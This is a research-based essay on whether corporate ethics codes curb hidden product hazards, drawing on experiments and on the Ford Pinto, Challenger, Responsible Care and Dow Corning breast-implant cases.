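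This argument is weaker than it looks because it compares each version with the group that had no code, not with the other versions. The code with a foreword about values counted as effective with an average of 6.52, while the code with a foreword that warned against violations did not, although its average was nearly the same at 6.63. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance alone would produce differences as large as those among the ten versions nearly half the time. The evidence that reading a code shifted the answers is stronger than the evidence that one design works better than another.

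Managers also considered two situations in which they could report someone else. In one, a colleague claimed to have lost a company phone that he had given to a relative. In the other, a line manager demanded a kickback from a supplier. Willingness to report was high without a code, at 9.2 on a scale from 2 to 12, and a code raised it by 0.6. Adding a description of a reporting channel to the code made no reliable difference, whether the channel led to the company's compliance officer or to an independent lawyer.

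Managers in research and development were about half a point less willing to report than managers in other functions. The researchers did not assign anyone to a function, so they could not say why. The gap is small, but it matters because research and development managers are the most likely to see a bad test result first.

### Software that cheats a test

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The experiment included a decision close to a hidden product risk. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years of experience. Each imagined starting as lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone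 of the company's culture. The rest read that the association's code was the backbone, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

Everyone then answered 11 questions about dilemmas at work, choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure. The researchers took most of the dilemmas from posts on an online forum for programmers and adapted others from *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* (Cleek and Leonard, 1998). In that earlier experiment, corporate codes did not influence the decisions of 150 business students.

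The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or for professionals. The researchers tracked whether the students opened the page with the code, and excluding the two who barely looked at it did not change the result. In an announcement from the researchers' university (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill said that keeping the code up to date was admirable but that they were "unable to find any effect" on developers' decisions.

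One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognized when regulators were testing the car and cut pollution only then. In the experiment, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to build software that would evade the test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. (The published counts label the choices only A and B, but none of the students who recognized the scandal would build the software, and the numbers fit that only if A means building it.)

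About two in five experienced developers said they would build the software, with or without the ethics code. Because the sample was small, the code's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 13-percentage-point drop in the share willing to build it to a 24-point rise. A 13-point drop would be well worth having, and the experiment does not rule it out.

Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterward, but only one of the 105 professionals did. The students who mentioned it were significantly less willing to build the software than those who did not. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from a code. The comparison was not randomized, though, and students who follow news about engineering scandals may already be more careful people.

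### When colleagues ignore the code

An employee reads the code once a year and sees her colleagues every day. Koetz and Hudson (2025), in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees' Unethical Decisions*, tested what happens when the two conflict. They asked 374 Americans in management jobs to read about Alex, a new manager at a technology company who is choosing a supplier. One of the candidates sends Alex an expensive phone. The researchers varied three facts at random:

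- the code either told employees to return all gifts from suppliers or did not say what to do about gifts;
- the penalty for a violation was either possible dismissal and prosecution, or a verbal warning and some training;
- Alex's colleagues either returned every gift or kept every gift.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely Alex was to keep the phone.

| Code and penalty | Colleagues return gifts | Colleagues keep gifts |
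|---|---|---|
| Unclear code, weak penalty | 2.22 | 5.18 |
| Unclear code, strong penalty | 1.75 | 5.59 |
| Clear code, weak penalty | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Clear code, strong penalty | 1.93 | 4.27 |

Changing the colleagues' behavior moved the average rating by about 3 points. When colleagues kept gifts, a clear code with a strong penalty lowered the rating by 0.9 points compared with an unclear code and a weak penalty. A clear code with a weak penalty had almost no effect. Even with a clear rule and the threat of dismissal, participants thought it slightly more likely than not that Alex would do what everyone else did.

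Koetz and Hudson also conclude that a strong penalty backfires if the code is unclear and colleagues misbehave. Their evidence is the difference between 5.18 and 5.59, which is small enough to be chance. There is much stronger evidence that adding a clear rule to a strong penalty helps, with a drop from 5.59 to 4.27.

The experiment may exaggerate how much more colleagues influence decisions than codes do. On a 7-point scale, participants rated the clear code only half a point higher than the unclear one for clarity and strictness, while their ratings of the colleagues' ethics differed by 2.7 points between the two versions. Many participants seem to have barely noticed the difference in the code, so a more memorable rule might have had more effect, but employees often barely notice their company's real code either.

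The researchers asked about Alex because people tend to underestimate how much others influence them. In an earlier round of the research, 34 participants read about a clear code, a strong penalty and colleagues who kept gifts. They made 22 statements that Alex would accept the phone because of what colleagues did, but only three such statements about what they would do themselves. Some also reasoned that the colleagues had gone unpunished, so the code must be "purely for show". In the main experiment, people who read about misbehaving colleagues rated the company's penalties as about 2 points weaker, although the stated penalties were the same. They inferred decoupling from the colleagues' conduct and gave the written policy less weight.

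### Honor codes, signatures and honesty pledges

Psychologists who study cheating can measure actual dishonesty, which most of these researchers cannot. Their best-known work on codes began with Mazar, Amir and Ariely's *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008). Students had a few minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10, and they could earn money for each grid they solved. Some handed in their answer sheets for checking. Others destroyed their sheets and reported only a total, which allowed them to lie. If the second group claimed noticeably more solved grids than the first, some of its members were cheating.

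In the first experiment, some students first wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while others listed ten books they had read in high school. Among the students who could cheat, those who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved an average of 1.45 fewer grids than those who had listed books. In another experiment, students who signed a statement that the task fell under their university's honor system claimed about as many grids as students whose answers the researchers checked. Mazar, Amir and Ariely argued that most people cheat only as far as they can without thinking worse of themselves, and that a moral reminder lowers that limit. If they were right, companies could reduce dishonesty cheaply by reminding employees of the code at the right moment.

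The Ten Commandments result did not replicate when 25 laboratories repeated the experiment under a shared plan published in advance (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018). In the main analysis, which covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people, participants who could cheat claimed an average of 0.11 more grids after recalling the commandments than after listing books. The prediction was that they would claim fewer, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The laboratories did not repeat the experiment with the honor statement, which is closer to a company code, so their result casts doubt on the theory behind the honor statement but does not directly test its effect.

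Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) claimed that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. They reported two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with a car insurer, covering more than 13,000 policies. Customers who signed at the top apparently declared about 10 percent more miles driven, which could raise their premiums. Several government agencies moved the signature on their forms to the top.

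In 2020 Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, a team that included all the original researchers, published six further experiments with nearly 5,800 people in total. Signing first had no effect on honesty. The team also released the data from the insurance experiment, and in August 2021 three researchers who run the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated them. Annual mileage normally clusters around typical values, with a few people driving very long distances, but in these data it was spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021.

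Explicit promises have done better than reminders or changing where people sign. In a 2024 experiment by Zickfeld and colleagues, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a game in which they earned money, reported their income and paid tax on what they reported. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of 21 honesty oaths or to no oath. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of tax that people paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one cut evasion nearly in half. The other 11 made no significant difference. Experts predicted the results better than laypeople did, but neither group identified the most effective oaths in advance.

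A promise to be honest can therefore reduce cheating, at least when people make it just before they have the chance to cheat and the wording happens to work. The annual certificate that many employees sign fits neither condition well, because it covers dozens of subjects and an employee may sign it ten months before she faces a difficult decision. In the game where the oath worked, each player also knew her true income, so she could not break her promise unknowingly.

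### Evidence from real workplaces

Codes are difficult to test in field experiments because each one covers a whole company. A randomized trial would need many companies willing to let chance decide whether they adopt a code. Giving the code to some offices and not others would be easier, but employees talk to one another and transfer between offices. Researchers have instead looked for occasions when outside events exposed some employees to more ethical instruction than others.

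In *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (2020), Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter studied a 2010 change to an American qualifying exam for investment advisers, which began to devote less space to rules and ethics and more to technical material. They compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the version with more on rules and ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. Because the researchers measured recorded misconduct at work, sometimes years after the exam, this is some of the most encouraging evidence that written rules can matter.

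It may have helped that advisers had to study the rules closely enough to pass, whereas an employee can click through a code in minutes. It may also have helped that the rules describe adviser misconduct, such as selling a client an unsuitable investment, in detail. The advisers were also not randomly assigned to an exam. Those who took the earlier one entered the profession at a different time, and the comparison within employers removes only some of the differences that might result.

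### The decision that nobody has simulated

In nearly all these experiments, one person makes one choice in a few minutes, and the scenario tells her what she needs to know. The student knows that the payment is a kickback, Alex knows who sent the phone, and even the developer in the Volkswagen dilemma learns at the outset that the software will evade a test. The main loser is usually the company, the tax authority or the experimenter.

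The decision about the infusion pumps would look different. In March, an engineer finds that 3 batteries out of 200 run hot. In April, a second test finds none. A committee of eight people from engineering, sales and legal meets in June and asks for a larger test, which the supplier delays until September. By then, hospitals are using 4,000 more pumps, and one nurse has reported a burning smell that might have come from another machine. Each member has seen part of the evidence and can reasonably say that it proves nothing yet. The patients who might be hurt are strangers to all of them, and no one at any meeting asks the committee to choose between an honest act and a dishonest one.

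## Why is a hidden product hazard harder for a code to reach than bribery or theft?

A code can deal with theft far more easily than with silence about a product hazard, because the two differ in who gains, who knows, how clear the evidence is, when the harm comes and how hard it is to speak up. An engineer who says nothing about a hot battery helps her employer, at least for now, and may believe she has nothing to report, whereas an employee who steals laptops harms her employer, knows she is stealing and leaves evidence in the form of missing laptops.

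### The company gains from silence

Managers, auditors and the ethics officer all want to catch a thief, because the company is the victim. A purchasing manager who takes a bribe also cheats her employer, but a salesman who pays one to win a contract brings in business. Even so, his bribe is a payment made on a particular day, and an auditor can look for it. If a company keeps selling infusion pumps with suspect batteries, its revenue continues with no such payment to find, and the ethics officer has to enforce the code against a decision that profits her own employer.

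Employees who keep quiet about a hazard may also feel loyal rather than dishonest. Dennis Gioia joined Ford in 1972 as a critic of business who hoped to change it from the inside, and a year later he was coordinating the company's recalls. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, first published in 1992, Gioia (2013) writes that foreign competition and new federal rules had made Ford's staff feel they had to defend themselves against outsiders. He noticed his own view shifting toward the company's.

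### Scattered knowledge and ambiguous evidence

Ford introduced the Pinto, a small car, in 1970, after taking it from inception to production in about 25 months, when the industry average was 43. It had told its engineers to keep the car under $2,000 and 2,000 pounds. Ford was already making the production tools when crash tests at 31 miles per hour showed that a rear-end collision often ruptured the fuel tank. Eight of the 11 cars had potentially catastrophic ruptures, and Ford had modified the other three to protect the tank. One possible modification would have cost $11 a car.

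Gioia's office did not know about these tests. It had a few field reports of Pintos burning after slow rear-end collisions. Gioia was overseeing about 100 active recalls, and he treated something as a problem only if it happened often or had a directly traceable cause. The Pinto fires met neither condition. One report came with photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died, and he filed it without flagging it. He asked his department to review the case only after he saw a burned Pinto at a company depot. Everyone in the department, including Gioia, voted against recommending a recall.

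The test engineers knew why the tanks ruptured, and the recall office knew that cars were burning. The company could miss the connection without either group lying. A thief, by contrast, knows all the important facts about the theft, so her confession alone can settle the case.

The crash tests eventually reached Gioia's office, which reopened the case and compared the Pinto with other small cars, many of which also did badly in slow collisions. The Pinto was the worst of them, but its tank ruptured at speeds not dramatically lower than theirs, and the group again voted against a recall. An investigator who catches a thief does not ask whether employees at rival companies steal nearly as much, but comparing a car with its rivals is reasonable because no car is perfectly safe and Ford could not recall every model with a potential problem.

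Gioia (1992) explained his votes with the idea of a script, a mental framework for interpreting events and deciding how to respond. The recall office's script covered frequency and cause, and such scripts usually leave out moral considerations. A code that put customers' safety first would have made little difference to the vote unless the recall criteria had also changed. Gioia was recalling events from nearly twenty years earlier, and he had reasons to look for an explanation favorable to himself. Still, he defended the decision to his business students for several years but then came to think that he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road.

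### What is in dispute about the Pinto

In the best-known version of the story, Ford worked out that paying for deaths was cheaper than fixing the car. An internal memo listed the cost of a fix as $137 million, or $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles. It listed the benefit as $49.5 million, from preventing 180 deaths valued at $200,000 each, 180 burn injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned cars at $700 each. Gioia presents this calculation as a reason Ford rejected the change to the tank.

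The legal scholar Gary Schwartz disputed that reading in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He argued that Ford had prepared the memo for federal regulators, that it dealt with fires after rollovers rather than rear-end collisions, and that no one had shown that the Pinto's designers relied on it. The figure of 12.5 million vehicles supports him because it far exceeds the number of Pintos. People also disagree about the death toll. In 1977, the journalist Mark Dowie estimated at least 500 burn deaths, while federal investigators counted 27 deaths in rear-end fires.

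The courts also left the matter unsettled. In 1978 a civil jury ordered Ford to pay a burn victim $125 million in punitive damages, which a judge later cut sharply. Indiana separately prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenage girls burned to death in a Pinto, and the jury acquitted the company. At the time of the crash tests, the federal fuel-tank standard was only a proposal, so the design broke no law.

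In every account, people at Ford had alarming test results and knew of a cheap fix. But if Schwartz is right, the case is less about executives who put a price on human lives than about people who could not agree that the car was defective. A code is more likely to restrain such executives, because they would know they were breaking it.

### How a deviation becomes normal

People who live with an ambiguous warning long enough may stop treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets were supposed to hold back hot gas. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had unexpectedly eroded one of the seals. They studied the damage and calculated that the seal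 could have withstood more, and the flights continued. Each flight that returned with eroded seals and an unharmed crew seemed to confirm that some erosion was acceptable.

The night before the last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer objected that the weather was too cold for the seals. They could not prove that the seals would fail. NASA managers challenged them, and the manufacturer's managers withdrew the objection.

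Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules, including its procedures for accepting a known risk. An ethics officer searching their files would have found few violations. Petty theft can also become normal in an office, but an outside auditor can still compare the receipts with the expense rules. At NASA, the engineers had revised the standard itself as they went along, supporting each revision with data and calculations. The committee with the hot batteries could do the same by deciding in April that 3 in 200 is ordinary variation, then treating 5 in 200 as only slightly above normal.

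### Harm that comes later, to nobody in particular

A theft has a known victim, but a product hazard is at first only a probability that someone will be harmed. The 180 deaths in Ford's memo come to about one for every 69,000 vehicles. Nobody can tell by looking at a vehicle whether it will be involved in a death, which may come years after the sale.

Gioia took the danger to people's lives seriously, and early in the job he sometimes woke at night wondering whether he had missed something. That worry soon faded, and he came to weigh lives with detachment because he thought emotion would paralyze him. Seeing one burned car moved him to act after a file of reports had not. An engineer who finds a fault before anyone gets hurt has no visible harm like this to prompt action.

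### How the moral question drops out of view

Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, argued that people deceive themselves about moral decisions until the moral side fades from view. They identified four things that help:

- euphemisms;
- a slippery slope, on which each step looks much like the last;
- mistakes about what caused a harm;
- the limits of seeing a situation from one's own position.

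All four have counterparts at Ford or NASA. They concluded that ethics training has only limited effects if it ignores this self-deception.

*Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) describes how ethical concerns fade when people make a decision. Beforehand, people predict that they will act on their values. While deciding, they ask what makes sense for them at that moment, and afterward they remember having behaved better than they did. An employee who signs the annual certificate is predicting how she will act, but by the time the battery results arrive she may be thinking about a delivery date.

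Penalties can make ethical fading worse. Cooley's *Ethical Fading* quotes an account of an experiment in which people who faced a possible fine for breaking an agreement cheated more than those who faced none. The possible fine led people to see the choice as financial rather than ethical. This helps explain why a company might treat a safety penalty as a business expense. A large and likely enough fine should still deter people who think only about money.

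The direct evidence for fading is thin. Rees and colleagues rely mainly on experiments that they or others ran for different purposes. In one, negotiators who might win $100 misrepresented their information more often than those who might win $1. The larger prize may have pushed the ethical question out of their minds, but people who knowingly lied for the money would have behaved the same way. This matters for codes because a reminder may help someone who has overlooked the ethical question but will do little for someone who has already considered it and made a choice.

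### Why people avoid writing a concern down

A written report of theft protects the company, while a memo warning that a battery could burn patients may protect the patients but also gives their lawyers evidence that the company knew. When Gioia ran recalls at Ford, the legal office prohibited public use of the word "problem", even in service bulletins, because it suggested that the company admitted fault. The approved word was "condition", and "failure" was also forbidden. General Motors later gave employees a much longer list of words to avoid.

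The later history of the cost-benefit memo suggests that Ford's lawyers had reason to urge cautious wording. If Schwartz is right, the memo had little to do with the Pinto's tank, yet it did more than any other document to convince the public that Ford had traded lives for money. But cautious wording also misleads colleagues. A manager in another department who reads that a battery has a "thermal condition" may not realize that someone is worried about burns. An engineer may have a code that encourages her to speak up and a lawyer who has told her which words to leave out. The lawyer's advice is more specific, and she can follow it by writing nothing about the hazard.

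### A certain cost now or an uncertain one later

Suppose recalling the infusion pumps would cost $10 million this quarter, while keeping quiet has a 90 percent chance of costing nothing and a 10 percent chance of costing $100 million in lawsuits several years from now. Both choices cost $10 million on average. Psychologists have found that people facing a sure loss often gamble to avoid it, even when the gamble is no better on average. The managers who choose silence may also have left the company before any lawsuits are filed. Gioia left Ford in 1975, three years before the company recalled the Pinto.

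In a 2009 experiment by Kern and Chugh, described by Rees and colleagues, negotiators under time pressure were more likely to lie and to seek inside information when they saw the outcome as a possible loss rather than a possible gain. Without time pressure, the difference disappeared. A committee deciding on a recall faces a loss and often a deadline. More time might make its members more honest, but if the product is dangerous, the company would also have to stop shipments while they decide.

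### Four steps, with invented numbers

Someone must recognize a concern, raise it, get a hearing from a person with authority and persuade that person to act. The numbers below are invented to show how these steps combine.

| Situation | Recognized | Raised | Heard | Acted on | Concerns that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 24% |
| A code improves only raising | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 27% |
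| Every step improves | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 41% |
| A hazard that is hard to recognize | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 10% |
| The same hazard, and a code improves only raising | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 12% |

The last column is the product of the four chances in each row. In the second row, employees raise 80 percent of the concerns they recognize instead of 70 percent, but only about 3 more concerns in every 100 reach a result. When a hazard is hard to recognize, the same improvement adds between 1 and 2 in every 100.

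People are less likely to recognize a hazard when the evidence is ambiguous, when they have grown used to the warning signs, or when they no longer see the decision as an ethical one. Those who do recognize it are less willing to raise it if they fear creating evidence. Because knowledge is divided across the company, the concern is also less likely to reach the right person, and the knowledge that a recall will certainly cost money discourages that person from acting. A hotline mainly helps people raise the concern.

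The illustration treats the steps as independent, which is too simple. Employees who see managers fix problems will probably report more, so improving the last step could also improve the second. Improving one step could also weaken another, for example if a new hotline brings in hundreds of minor complaints and managers stop listening carefully to any of them.

### A test in the chemical industry

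If this argument is right, a code should do more to prevent failures that quickly hurt the company than harm that falls slowly on outsiders. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care program offers a rough test because it covered both. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created the program in the late 1980s, after a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. All members had to adopt the program.

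Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. It was an industry code rather than a code of ethics in the strict sense, and the researchers who evaluated it measured pollution and accidents at plants, not hazards in the chemicals the plants sold. But its safety commitments were written down, companies adopted them voluntarily, and for about the first 15 years companies largely vouched for their own compliance.

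Each member set its own targets. Every year it assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The pollution code required ongoing reductions without specifying an amount, so a company could have met it by using less office paper, as King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so over the codes.

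Outsiders had trouble learning what members did. In 1992 an advocacy group telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded and that 17 percent of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question.

### Toxic pollution

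King and Lenox used the federal government's public register of toxic releases to follow 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and branch of the industry. Companies whose emissions were higher than predicted were more likely to belong to the program.

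In King and Lenox's simpler models, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences among companies or facilities, but that method depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The results are weak evidence that the program made members worse, and they don't suggest that it made them better.

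Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn outside attention to the companies that stayed out. They also mention that members may simply have reported their emissions more thoroughly and so looked dirtier at the start. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

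Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Because companies chose whether to join the self-regulation program, they looked for influences that would push a company to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant in question. In their example, local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, and membership also covers its plant in Louisiana, where New Jersey politics should have no direct effect on pollution. Using this method, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of progress.

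The method fails if Dow responds to New Jersey by changing its practices everywhere. The size of the estimate also depends on the sample and the model. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found no average change in pollution per employee, though some of its analyses showed increases of 7 to 9 percent in toxic air pollution. Neither version of the paper shows the reduction that the pollution code promised, and neither does King and Lenox's work.

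### Accidents at the plants

The result for accidents may have been different. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital. Plants in the program had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants, according to the presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. But more dangerous plants may have been more likely to join, so this simple comparison could hide a benefit.

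To correct for this, the researchers used a federal rule on certain hazardous air pollutants. Companies that emitted mostly those chemicals had to cut them anyway, so they could join the program at little extra cost. Equipment for cleaning exhaust gas should not prevent a fall or an explosion. The researchers estimated that members' plants had 1.32 accidents per 100 plants each year with the program and would have had 4.31 without it, a reduction of 2.99, or 69 percent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, the estimated reduction was only 0.66.

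The larger estimate was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and the reduction in fatal accidents was not significant. The researchers also estimated that, without the program, members' plants would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants involving fires, explosions, leaks or breaches of standards related to the codes. That is more than their estimate of 4.31 for all accidents, which should include these, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

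The benefit may not have lasted either. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 through 2010 and found that membership did not significantly reduce accidents. Perhaps the program helped only in its early years, or perhaps the rest of the industry caught up after 1992, when federal regulators introduced a safety standard for chemical processes that applied to both members and non-members.

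### After outside auditors arrived

Critics had long blamed the program's weak results on the lack of outside checks. In 2002, the association approved mandatory certification by independent auditors, effective in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change. They found no discernible effect on emissions among 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect.

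Certification may have done little because auditors confirmed that a company had a management system and was making progress, but did not require it to meet any emissions limit. The codes may also have had little left to add. In a 2013 draft of the emissions research, Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 13 percent of the program's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002. Accidents are also rare enough that the researchers could have missed a modest improvement.

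Membership may even have reduced outside scrutiny. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) found that members' facilities received fewer planned safety inspections than other facilities, and that those inspections may have been more lenient. If inspectors relax because a company has joined a program, the loss of outside pressure offsets some of the pressure the program adds inside the company.

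### Visible failures or expensive ones?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to what each costs the company. An explosion wrecks equipment, raises insurance premiums and exposes the company to lawsuits. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying closer attention to safety, and workers have good reason to cooperate. To reduce pollution, a company often has to buy new equipment or redesign a process, and if no rule limits the pollutant, it may get nothing back.

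The comparison fits the argument about hidden hazards but supports it only weakly. The two findings come from separate analyses with different assumptions, and the finding on accidents barely passes a lenient statistical test. The trade association also had its own reasons to care about explosions, since a disaster at one plant damaged every member's reputation.

The pollution was also public. Anyone could look up a plant's reported emissions in the federal register, as King and Lenox did. Members still showed no sign of improving faster than nonmembers, so the cost of a failure to the company seems to have mattered more than whether outsiders could see it. A defective product can also cost its maker a great deal, but usually only after someone traces an injury to it. Until then, the infusion-pump company has even less reason to act than the chemical companies had, because no public register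 lists its battery tests.

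## Why did Dow Corning's ethics program not catch the trouble with its breast implants?

Dow Corning's ethics auditors mostly asked about bribes, gifts and distributors, and they relied on managers to tell them which issues mattered. The program therefore had no reliable way to learn when an engineer or salesman was worried about breast implants. Admirers considered the program a pioneer, so its failure is a harder test of ethics codes than the failure of a company that never tried. Dow Chemical, whose ethics office is described earlier, owned Dow Corning jointly with the glassmaker Corning, but Dow Corning's program was separate and about twenty years older.

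### Six executives and a three-year cycle

Dow Corning started its ethics program in 1976, when American companies were under pressure over secret payments to foreign officials. John Ludington, who led the company, appointed six executives to a Business Conduct Committee. Each spent up to six weeks a year on this work and reported directly to the board. Two members were responsible for auditing every business operation every three years. In an audit, they met for three hours with up to 35 employees and encouraged them to raise ethical issues. The results went to the board's Audit and Social Responsibility Committee.

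The auditors asked, for example, whether the company had lost business by refusing to give gifts to officials, whether employees had a financial interest in a distributor, and which company policies conflicted with local practice. These questions suit a sales office abroad, but none would prompt an engineer to describe a worrying test result.

John Swanson, who managed the company's internal communications, headed the effort. He said the audits made it "virtually impossible for employees to consciously make an unethical decision". The program had features that the sentencing guidelines would reward fifteen years later, such as regular reviews and direct access to the board. But Swanson's claim covered only conscious decisions, and people can approve a hazardous product without thinking they are doing anything wrong.

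### Three improvements at once

Two Texas surgeons, Frank Gerow and Thomas Cronin, invented the silicone breast implant in the early 1960s, using Dow Corning's silicone. The implant was a silicone rubber envelope filled with silicone gel. Dow Corning began selling it in 1964, after two years of clinical trials by the surgeons. No federal rules governed such devices at the time.

By the mid-1970s, rivals were selling softer implants, and doctors were asking Dow Corning for a new one. The company decided to introduce three changes together: a seamless envelope in new shapes, a more responsive gel and sterile packaging. It expected the combination to have a larger impact on the market, according to *The Dow Corning Corporation*, a University of Virginia teaching case.

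*The Dow Corning Corporation* (Stocker, 1996), the opening part of a classroom case, describes an afternoon in June 1975 when a chemist had two hours to tell the leader of her product group whether to go ahead with production. Some of her co-workers feared that the thinner gel would seep through the implant's envelope more easily and let silicone move around the body. The company had tested the gel on rats and monkeys for two weeks and on rabbits for three months. The rabbits had some local reactions, which the testers blamed on the surgery. Because the case was written for teaching and changes the chemist's name by agreement with the company, it is better evidence of the problem she faced than of her exact words or thoughts.

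The chemist is reassured by a finding that the new gel seemed no more likely to migrate than the old one, but the endnotes of the University of Virginia case attribute it to a report dated December 12, 1975, six months after her decision. She may have seen early results, though the company had no finished report on migration when she had to decide.

The implant product group drew its members from the lower ranks of several departments. According to the University of Virginia case, Dow Corning had reorganized in 1967 so that such groups could make decisions without waiting for senior managers. This sped up product launches, but it also meant that employees well below the board that would soon receive ethics reports could make decisions about a medical implant.

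Tom Talcott, a materials engineer, objected to the new implants and resigned in February 1976. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that in a 1976 memo he had urged the company to work harder to make the implant envelopes uniform and free of flaws. He later said he left because managers were ignoring his warnings. A company executive told the newspaper that Talcott left because he could not get along with his supervisor. By then Talcott had been an expert witness in about 30 lawsuits against Dow Corning, and the executive was defending the company in those suits, so neither man was neutral. The memo is stronger evidence because Talcott wrote it before there was any litigation.

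It is hard to blame the ethics program for missing Talcott's warning, since he left in the year it began, but that timing does not excuse missing the later warnings.

### What surgeons and patients learned

Small amounts of silicone could seep through an implant's intact envelope, which is called gel bleed. If the envelope ruptured, the gel itself could escape. Women could also develop contracture, in which scar tissue tightens around the implant and makes the breast hard or painful.

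Dow Corning (1995) published excerpts from twenty years of its package inserts and booklets to show that it had disclosed these problems. The inserts went to surgeons, and doctors handed out the booklets, which were written for patients. The table compares the excerpts with what the company's staff had written by then.

| Year | Inside the company | What the company told surgeons or patients |
|---|---|---|
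| 1973 | | Surgeons: the new, thinner envelope is somewhat more fragile |
| 1975–76 | Co-workers worry about seepage; Talcott wants envelopes without flaws | Surgeons: gel implants slowly "bleed" minute quantities of silicone |
| 1977–79 | A 1977 memo reports an unusual number of ruptures | Patients: the implant should last "for a natural lifetime" |
| 1980 | A salesman complains about a questionable batch | Patients: it should last a lifetime, but there are only about 20 years of experience |
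| 1983 | | Surgeons: an implant may not last as long as the patient |
| 1985 | A jury has ruled against the company | Surgeons: normal activity can cause rupture, some patients report immune reactions, and the long-term effects of loose gel are unknown |

The Los Angeles Times' *Data Raises New Concerns on Breast Implant Safety* described the 1977 memo, among other papers. The salesman wrote in 1980 that putting the batch on the market "has to rank right up there with the Pinto gas tank", according to Time.

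The excerpts show that Dow Corning told surgeons about gel bleed in 1976, so it did not keep the basic fact secret until the 1990s. They also show that it was less candid with patients than with surgeons. A booklet from the early 1970s predicted that implants would last a natural lifetime but added that nobody could give "an unequivocal answer", because no one had yet had an implant for a full life span. The booklet for 1977 to 1979, as the company quotes it, made the same prediction without the qualification, even though Talcott's warning and the memo on ruptures had come just before.

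Surgeons told many patients to massage their breasts regularly to prevent contracture. Some internal memos suggested that massage could break the implants, and the 1985 insert warned surgeons that it might wear out the envelope. A woman unaware of this risk could damage her implant by following her doctor's advice.

### Lawsuits, secrecy and bankruptcy

In 1977 a Cleveland woman whose implants had ruptured settled with Dow Corning for $170,000. Maria Stern won the first major verdict in 1984, with $211,000 in compensatory damages and $1.5 million in punitive damages. *Silicone Breast Implant Litigation* (Schleiter, 2010) reports that Stern claimed the implants had caused autoimmune disease, and that her lawyers used internal documents suggesting the company knew of high rupture rates and gel bleed. A court order then sealed the documents, and few people outside the company noticed the case.

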